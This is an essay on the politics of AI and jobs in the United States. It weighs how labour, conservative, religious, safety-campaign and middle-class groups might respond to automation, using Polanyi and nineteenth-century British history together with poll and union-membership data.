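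Predictions of mass unemployment divide the left too. Nuno Teles argues in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) that the left should reject them, because AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term while employers use it to reduce skill and pay. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Hart-Landsberg does not expect a "jobs apocalypse" either. He thinks that AI agents are unreliable and too expensive, and that the real problem is the class interests of the people who develop them.

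Teles identifies a real danger, since a clerk who believes software will replace her next year may accept a pay cut to stay, whether or not the software works. The payroll records show no such effect on base salaries so far. Hart-Landsberg's argument is riskier for unions to rely on because it depends on weaknesses in AI that developers are working hard to remove.

### The Republican split

Michael Toscano, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, uses Polanyi to explain the quarrel among Republicans. In Compact magazine in late 2025, he argued that both halves of the double movement were inside Trump's coalition. Technology investors wanted to transform the country, while families, religious believers and workers wanted protection from them. As in Polanyi's account of the 1830s, the government was helping to impose the change. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 set dozens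 of federal agencies to work on winning "global dominance" in AI.

Toscano wanted Trump to bring both sides into the government and oversee a bargain between them. He proposed a working group on technology and the family, a council to connect the White House's science and faith offices, and a summit with unions. He also wanted managers, drivers and unions to negotiate a national plan for driverless lorries. He is interested in jobs largely because of their effect on marriage. He says steady work makes working-class men more likely to marry, and that truckers marry at higher rates than men in other blue-collar jobs.

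He calls the protective response "natural, necessary, and inevitable", which repeats the weakest part of Polanyi's theory. His claim that it splits the party "down the middle" also makes the two sides sound more equal than they are. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps:

- The sceptics include Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. They tend to be religious or populist, and they worry about children, workers and the power of technology companies.
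- The optimists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, want to develop AI as fast as possible. They are the smallest camp but have had the most influence on the administration.
- Most elected Republicans are somewhere in between. They generally favour business and usually side with the optimists, but will make cheap concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their power.

The sceptics have public opinion behind them. Toscano's institute found that Trump voters opposed a ban on state AI laws by two to one. But the magazine notes that the sceptics' proposals are often vague, especially about labour, an uncomfortable subject for Republicans. Republicans can easily restrict children's chatbots, but limiting layoffs would mean regulating employers, which the party has opposed for decades. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, adds that turning against AI would alienate the technology investors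 who have recently joined the coalition.

Humans First, a conservative group chaired by a veteran of the Tea Party movement, has protested against data centres and expects Trump to come round to its view. But an unnamed source told Axios that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

Some people are hard to place on either side. Brad Littlejohn, who compares unconstrained AI to a runaway train, advises the Alliance for a Better Future, which The American Conservative calls a socially conservative policy group. Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, lists a group of that name as an ally of the technology investors and says it spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in 2026 (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*).

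### Churches and safety campaigners

Many of the Republican sceptics draw on Christian social thought, and they welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on the dangers of AI and other technology. Leo chose his name partly after Leo XIII, who in 1891 defended workers' right to form associations and to earn enough to live on. A church can reach people in both parties and every class, including those who would never join a union. Catholic teaching also treats work as part of human dignity, which is close to Polanyi's objection to treating labour as a commodity.

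The Catholics who backed factory laws in nineteenth-century Austria had allies in government who could pass them. American churches can persuade lawmakers, but they can't pass a law or stop a company's work, and they have not yet brought about any American limit on AI layoffs.

AI safety campaigners have far more money. By November 2026 Anthropic had given $40 million to the Public First network, according to Gage, twice the figure known earlier in the campaign. The network wants binding rules for the most advanced developers because it believes their systems could cause a catastrophe. In the general election, most of the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost. Much of its money comes from Anthropic, which sells AI to employers. That doesn't make the network's concern about catastrophe insincere, but Anthropic would have less reason to fund a campaign to stop employers from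 replacing people with its products.

Gage distinguishes the safety campaigners from "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI. One of the populist groups, Guardrails Alliance, gets money from teachers' unions and from employees of AI companies. All ten candidates whom these groups opposed in the general election lost, though most were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The populists are closer to organised labour than the safety campaigners are, but their stated goal is to make the industry's money "politically toxic". That would help workers only if the winning candidates then passed measures to help them.

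### What AI companies offer

AI companies have made bigger promises to displaced workers than most politicians have. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, summarises their plans. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a national wealth fund that AI companies would help finance, and a tax on robots. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested wealth funds, taxes on computing power and a programme to help workers who lose their jobs to automation. It modelled the programme on the American scheme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, which never covered people displaced by machines.

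A wealth fund would have to be enormous to replace anyone's wages. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent annually would give each of 270 million adults about $150 a year. If it paid only five million displaced workers, each would get $8,000, but someone would have to decide who counted as displaced by AI.

The essay argues that such offers can't produce a lasting settlement, because social contracts usually come from affected people forcing concessions from the powerful. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from popular movements that wanted something more radical. An AI company that drafts a settlement now does so before the people affected have organised, and the public may well see it as an attempt to protect the company's position. The essay predicts that once many people are losing their jobs, they will demand much more, such as the right to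 refuse automation at their workplace.

British history suggests that protection can come from above, but that workers need power to keep it. Labourers had not organised to demand the Speenhamland scale, and they had no votes with which to defend it when Parliament took it away.

The companies' proposals also depend on Congress, which would have to create a wealth fund or a robot tax. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president has helped finance the campaign for light regulation. Sanders had already introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024, so OpenAI could support an existing demand instead of presenting the idea as its own.

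A binding promise would be more convincing. The essay suggests commitments that take effect automatically, such as a duty on AI companies to share profits and compensate workers once measured unemployment reaches a certain level. If workers could enforce such a commitment in court, it would count as enacted protection even though a company had offered it. Its value would depend on the trigger, because one based on the unemployment rate could miss graduates who settle for jobs that don't need a degree.

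The essay's author expects a real backlash only if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, and admits the number is arbitrary. The votes against data centres show that hostility to the industry already exists without such a rise, but those votes were not mainly about jobs, so they don't test the prediction.

Experts have also issued warnings. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a short statement about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists what AI would do to the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

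### Are these the new Tory reformers?

Like Richard Oastler, the Tory land agent who campaigned for the ten-hour day, Hawley and Bannon are men of the right who distrust a new industrial elite and defend an older way of life against it. Sanders and Bannon's appearance on one stage also recalls Oastler's pact with the Huddersfield workers, who disagreed with him about politics and religion.

The Tories' landowning supporters, however, lived on rents, so they could oppose the mill-owners without risking their income. Republican politicians compete for donations from technology investors, so they are much less independent of the industry.

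Oastler also had the support of the textile workers' committees, which had a single demand, a ten-hour working day, that a factory inspector could check with a clock. The Pro-Human Assembly has no network of office workers behind it and no agreed demand about jobs. Such a demand would also be harder to write. The ten-hour limit worked because mills still needed people to mind the machines, but a shorter day doesn't help a clerk whose employer no longer needs them.

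The heads of AI companies who ask for regulation are more like John Fielden, the cotton manufacturer who steered the Ten Hours Act through the Commons. But Fielden's law restricted the use of labour in mills like his own. Anthropic has campaigned for safety rules that would bind it, but has only suggested ideas about jobs.

Today's workers can vote, so they need sponsors less than the mill hands did. If they had a clear demand and an organisation to press it, they could make politicians of both parties compete to adopt it.

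### Whose cause is wide enough?

Polanyi thought a class could lead successfully only if its cause also served people outside it. The residents come closest to meeting this condition. Farmers, Black neighbourhoods, conservative activists and anyone with an electricity bill can support them, and governors of both parties have given way to them. This breadth of support would satisfy Polanyi's condition for defending land and household budgets, but not for defending work, because a developer can meet nearly all the residents' demands and still sell software that replaces office staff.

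Safety campaigners have the broadest cause in principle, since everyone has an interest in staying alive. But they are asking people to believe in a danger most have not experienced, and they could get every rule they want without saving a job. The populist right defends family and community, which matter to people of all classes, but it depends on a party that is reluctant to restrict employers.

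Unions are the only group whose main purpose is to protect work, and most Americans say they want workers protected. But unions fail Polanyi's test for now because their members want opposite things from the AI industry. Electricians could change this, since AI companies can't build data centres without them and badly need their support against local bans. Hogan argues in Jacobin that construction unions are well placed to demand job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. They could, for instance, refuse to campaign for a data centre unless its developer paid into a fund for displaced office workers. So far their leaders have talked mainly about construction jobs and responsible growth, and the unions' leverage will shrink once the data centres are built.

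## Is the middle class siding with workers or with owners?

The middle class that won the vote in 1832 included manufacturers and merchants who hired labour and gained when it was cheap. Today's middle class consists mainly of people who sell their own labour for a salary. Of 147 million American employees in 2025, about 63 million had managerial, professional or related jobs, including roughly 16.5 million managers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even managers who can decide to replace their teams with software can lose their own jobs to it if their superiors so choose.

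Office workers have less to gain from a harsher labour market than a Lancashire mill-owner had in 1834. But many own homes and shares, and many expect AI to improve their jobs. Their opinions are currently closer to those of other workers than to those of AI companies, though most have done little at work to support either side.

### What siding with owners would mean now

After 1832, middle-class voters sided with the elite by electing MPs who cut poor relief and refused workers the vote. A middle-class employee could side with AI companies and their investors in less dramatic ways, such as voting for candidates who oppose limits on automation, objecting to taxes that would compensate people who lose their jobs, staying out of a union, or helping her employer automate a colleague's work. The same person may do some of these things and not others. For example, a software engineer can vote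 for higher taxes on the rich while automating the accounts department.

### How professionals vote and what they want

Before the 2026 midterms, voters with a postgraduate degree preferred Democratic to Republican candidates for Congress by 59 percent to 29, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Voters who had never been to college preferred Republicans by 41 percent to 31. A degree is a rough guide to class, since a graduate may be a teacher or a banker, and the split is older than ChatGPT. But the split leaves many professionals and manual workers in opposing parties, which makes it harder for them to campaign together.

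The gap can narrow. In Virginia, voters without degrees favoured Republicans by 13 points in the 2021 election for governor and by 5 points in the 2024 presidential election. In 2025 they backed the Democrat for governor, Abigail Spanberger, by 50 to 49. The Center for American Progress attributes that year's working-class shift mainly to nonwhite voters, and AI may have played no part in it.

A person's vote for a party is weak evidence of what they want done about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that support for regulating AI did not differ significantly by occupation. They also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. Respondents with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job had a weaker preference than others for safety over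 innovation, but a stronger preference for government rules over self-regulation by technology companies. None of the regulations included severance pay or limits on layoffs.

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026), of Oxford University and the AI developer Google DeepMind, asked people how likely AI was to replace their own job. Among 1,667 British respondents, white-collar workers who felt more threatened were further left on economic questions, but there was no clear link among manual and service workers. White-collar workers who felt one standard deviation more threatened were about 0.14 standard deviations further left, which is half the gap in economic views between people in high-income and low-income households. This fits Thewissen and Rueda's finding that the risk of automation affects the views of well-paid people more.

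In the four countries Jacobs studied, fear of AI was not clearly linked to support for right-wing or populist parties, unlike exposure to robots in Western Europe. But he surveyed each person only once, so left-wing office workers may simply be more inclined to believe that AI threatens their jobs.

### Insecurity across classes

Professionals and other workers largely agree about who will gain from AI. In June 2026 Ipsos polled 1,533 Americans in the workforce for *AI at Work* (2026), a brief from Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. Fifty-one percent thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6 percent thought most or all would go to workers. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, a share that varied little by education or income.

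Graduates also have recent reasons to feel insecure. *The rise of white-collar socialists* (Ma, 2026) reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in March 2026, up from 3.9 percent four years earlier and above the overall rate of 4.2 percent. Technology companies had cut about 140,000 American jobs in 2026 by early July, more than any other industry, though AI did not cause all of the cuts.

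Careers are harder to start in some occupations than in others. Entry-level job advertisements have fallen by about 35 percent since January 2023, according to *Same generation, same moment* by LRI Online, a labour-relations consultancy. Hiring had boomed shortly before then, so part of the fall was probably a return to normal. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports job growth in occupations young graduates tend to fill.

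Older professionals whose own jobs are safe could still side with workers if their children can't start careers. A senior accountant, for example, may have a son who can't find a trainee post.

White-collar and blue-collar workers also value similar things about work. Jacobs sorted employed people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India by what they mainly valued in their jobs. A third valued the work itself, 26 percent the pay, 23 percent the company of others and 17 percent the status, and these shares differed little between white-collar and blue-collar workers. Twenty-one percent of white-collar workers and 17 percent of blue-collar workers said they would not leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. Both groups therefore include people for whom money would not make up for losing their work, which gives the two groups a shared reason to ask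 for slower change as well as compensation.

### Are professionals joining unions?

College graduates like unions at least as much as other Americans do. Gallup (2026) found that 75 percent of graduates approved of unions in August 2026, compared with 66 percent of people with no more than a high-school education. The two groups were almost equally likely to want unions to have more influence, at 46 and 47 percent.

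Many union members are already middle class. People in managerial and professional occupations make up 45 percent of American union members. But nearly two-thirds of these are teachers, librarians, nurses, doctors and others in education and health care. Fewer than 4 percent work in computing and mathematics. The Bureau's figures also show why a programmer may see less reason to join than an electrician does:

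| Occupation | Union members, 2025 | Median weekly pay of members | Median weekly pay without a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, training and libraries | 32.5% | $1,483 | $1,130 |
| Construction and extraction | 16.4% | $1,561 | $1,004 |
| Office and administrative support | 8.7% | $1,145 | $963 |
| Legal | 7.3% | $1,791 | $1,984 |
| Arts, entertainment and media | 6.6% | $2,032 | $1,387 |
| Computing and mathematics | 3.7% | $1,665 | $2,045 |

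Union members in computing earn $380 a week less than their non-union colleagues. Unions probably don't cause this gap. Many members may work for governments and universities, which pay less than large technology companies. Still, a programmer who compares union and non-union pay won't see the $557 advantage that a construction worker sees.

Nearly 170,000 professionals joined unions in 2025, according to the Department for Professional Employees' *Union Membership and Density Among Professionals Grew Again in 2025* (2026), a statement from a coalition of 24 unions. Most of the growth was in state government and nonprofit organisations. Among professionals at nonprofits, union membership rose from 7.4 percent in 2022 to 8.9 percent in 2025. Growth was more modest at profit-making companies, where most of the AI-exposed office jobs are.

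In a typical recent case, more than 80 of the 124 eligible employees at the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, voted to join the Communications Workers of America, according to Slashdot's *Internet Archive Staffers Are Unionizing* (2026). Technical staff at the University of California have also unionised, and two of them describe how in Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026). Smith's *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (2026) reports that journalists who were already unionised, in the New York Times Guild, rallied in May 2026 for stronger AI protections, along with affordable health care, hybrid work and higher pay.

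KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's office staff have mostly stayed out of unions, though AI and immigration enforcement are giving them new reasons to join. They may have waited too long. A few years ago, technology companies competed for programmers, who could win concessions without a union, but AI has since eroded that leverage, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Google employees walked out in 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct claims, but two organisers interviewed for Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) ask why the tech workers' movement did not turn its victories into lasting power.

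Organising has also slowed across the economy. The number of American workers taking part in federally run union elections fell by 42 percent in 2025, to 82,625, according to Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers*.

### What professionals gain from AI

Graduates are as gloomy as everyone else about AI's effect on work in general, but many are hopeful about their own jobs. In the Ipsos poll, 46 percent of graduates thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19 percent of people with a high-school education. White-collar workers were also much more likely to use AI at work at least monthly, by 54 percent to 21 percent. Ten percent of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners. A professional can therefore agree that AI is bad for workers without expecting it to hurt her.

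Expecting to be replaced by AI doesn't necessarily turn people against it. In the four countries Jacobs studied, managers and professionals who thought AI was more likely to replace them tended to have a better opinion of its political effects. Among clerks, he found no clear link once he allowed for age, education and country. Perhaps the managers who use AI most are impressed by it and also see that it could do their job.

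Some professionals have also benefited from local AI booms. Antoniades and colleagues traced the Democratic gains in counties with more AI hiring partly to moderate voters who were pleased with the local economy, and partly to educated workers who moved in. A Democrat was president at the time, so if satisfied voters reward whoever is in office, the same prosperity could help Republicans under Trump. The Democratic gains are therefore poor evidence that professionals were siding with workers.

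### Shares, homes and licences

Many middle-class employees own a small part of the companies that may replace them. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58 percent of American families owned shares, directly or through retirement accounts, and about two-thirds owned their home.

Ownership can change people's politics. The political scientist Ben Ansell found that homeowners became less supportive of redistribution when their houses rose in value. In an English experiment, Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo gave participants money to invest in shares, and the participants' economic views moved somewhat to the right.

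But a typical shareholding is too small to make up for losing a career. Suppose a project manager earns $90,000 a year and has $150,000 of retirement savings in shares. If AI profits raised share prices by 20 percent, she would gain $30,000, or four months' salary. If she were then out of work for a year, she would lose three times as much in pay. Her shares give her a reason to favour AI companies only as long as she expects to keep her job.

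Owning a home can also make a job loss easier or harder to withstand. A homeowner can borrow against the house in a bad year, but someone with a large mortgage can't afford many months without a salary. Working Families Power, a progressive group, considered home ownership and savings when it classified voters as working class for a recent poll. Of the 2,511 people it questioned, 62 percent worried that AI could affect their own job, their household income or the job of someone close to them, The New Republic reports.

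Professional licences protect income more directly. About one in five employed Americans needs or holds a licence for an occupation such as law, medicine or teaching. Licensing laws keep out unlicensed competitors, and legislators can extend them to software. In 2025, Illinois banned therapy by AI, which protected therapists but not the receptionists at their clinics.

Licensing may not even protect a whole profession. A law firm can give document review to software as long as a qualified lawyer takes responsibility for the result. That lawyer keeps her job, while the paralegals and trainees who used to do the review may lose theirs. Restricting who may offer a service also tends to raise its price, which other workers may then have to pay. Most programmers, journalists and administrators have no licence to defend, so licensing can't protect much of the middle class either.

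### Balcazar's argument

Carlos Felipe Balcazar, a political scientist at University College London, thinks AI will make workers unlikely to unite. His *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* starts with a factory where an assembler earns about 70 percent of what a machine specialist earns. Automation threatens the assembler's job but makes the specialist more productive, so the specialist can ask for higher pay.

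In a law firm, the specialist would be a senior lawyer who drafts faster with AI, and the assembler would be a paralegal. If the assembler wants to strike, the specialist has two reasons not to join. She would lose earnings during the strike, and the settlement might cost her money, because employers often fund raises for lower-paid workers by holding down pay for higher-paid ones. The assemblers therefore protest with less help from the people whose absence would hurt the employer most. Balcazar expects top earners to keep more of the gains as a result, and to use their influence to resist redistribution.

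He contrasts this with the Luddites, who he thinks were united because machines destroyed so many skills at once. They were less united than he suggests, since the knitters and the croppers wanted different things.

The argument about incentives is stronger than the history, but the higher pay it predicts for some professionals has not yet appeared in ADP's data on base salaries. Unions can also unite people with very different prospects. Hollywood stars belong to the same union as actors who struggle to find work, and both groups joined the 2023 strike.

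Balcazar's division would also shrink if AI could do the specialist's job. The senior lawyer would then have the same reason to protest as the paralegal, but her employer would need her less. Professionals can put the most pressure on employers while AI still depends on their skills, but they also have the least personal reason to do so then.

### Three ways it could go

The middle class could join other workers, protect itself or support the owners of AI. A displaced insurance clerk would fare differently in each case:

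| Outcome | What professionals would do | What the clerk would get |
|---|---|---|
| Broad alliance | Campaign for laws and contracts that cover all occupations | Severance, wage insurance or a say before the firm automates |
| Protection for professionals alone | Defend licences and bargain for their own occupation | Nothing new |
| Support for AI owners | Oppose new limits and taxes, and rely on their skills and savings | Existing unemployment insurance, which might become harder to keep |

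The public shows little sign of actively supporting AI owners. Most graduates approve of unions, and people at every level of education expect AI to make work worse. In the 1830s, by contrast, the middle class pressed for a labour market and got one. But AI companies may not need middle-class support. If most office workers stay out of unions and vote on other issues, employers can automate without much opposition.

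Protection for professionals alone is closest to what has happened. A law protects therapists in Illinois, and union contracts protect Hollywood's writers and actors. This doesn't prove that these groups were indifferent to other workers. American unions usually bargain with one employer or industry at a time, so even a union that wanted to protect every clerk in the country could negotiate terms only for its own members. Protection can exclude other workers even when nobody intends it to. In Britain in 1867, better-paid workers got the vote but the poorest labourers did not, regardless of what the better-paid workers wanted.

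A broad alliance of professionals and manual workers has support in the polls and some of the organisation it needs, since both groups already belong to many of the same union federations. It lacks a demand that would require professionals to give something up. For example, a firm's senior staff might accept a smaller pay rise in return for a guaranteed number of trainee posts, or lawyers might support wage insurance for people who will never be lawyers. Polls on union approval alone don't measure how many professionals would make such a trade.

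The growth of a white-collar left doesn't settle which side the middle class is on either, because professionals may call themselves working class and still organise mainly with one another. Gustavo Gordillo, who helps lead the Democratic Socialists of America in New York, told the *New York Times* that "a lot of tech workers are working class". But in a 2021 survey of the organisation's members that Ma cites, 13 percent were white-collar workers, another 9 percent worked in technology, and 4 percent were blue-collar. The survey came before the AI boom, and the white-collar share had fallen since 2017.

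Nobody has yet followed the same professionals before and after AI changed their work, as Kurer did with routine workers in Europe. Until someone does, researchers can't tell whether a programmer who joins a union after a layoff changed their mind about unions or had always wanted to join.
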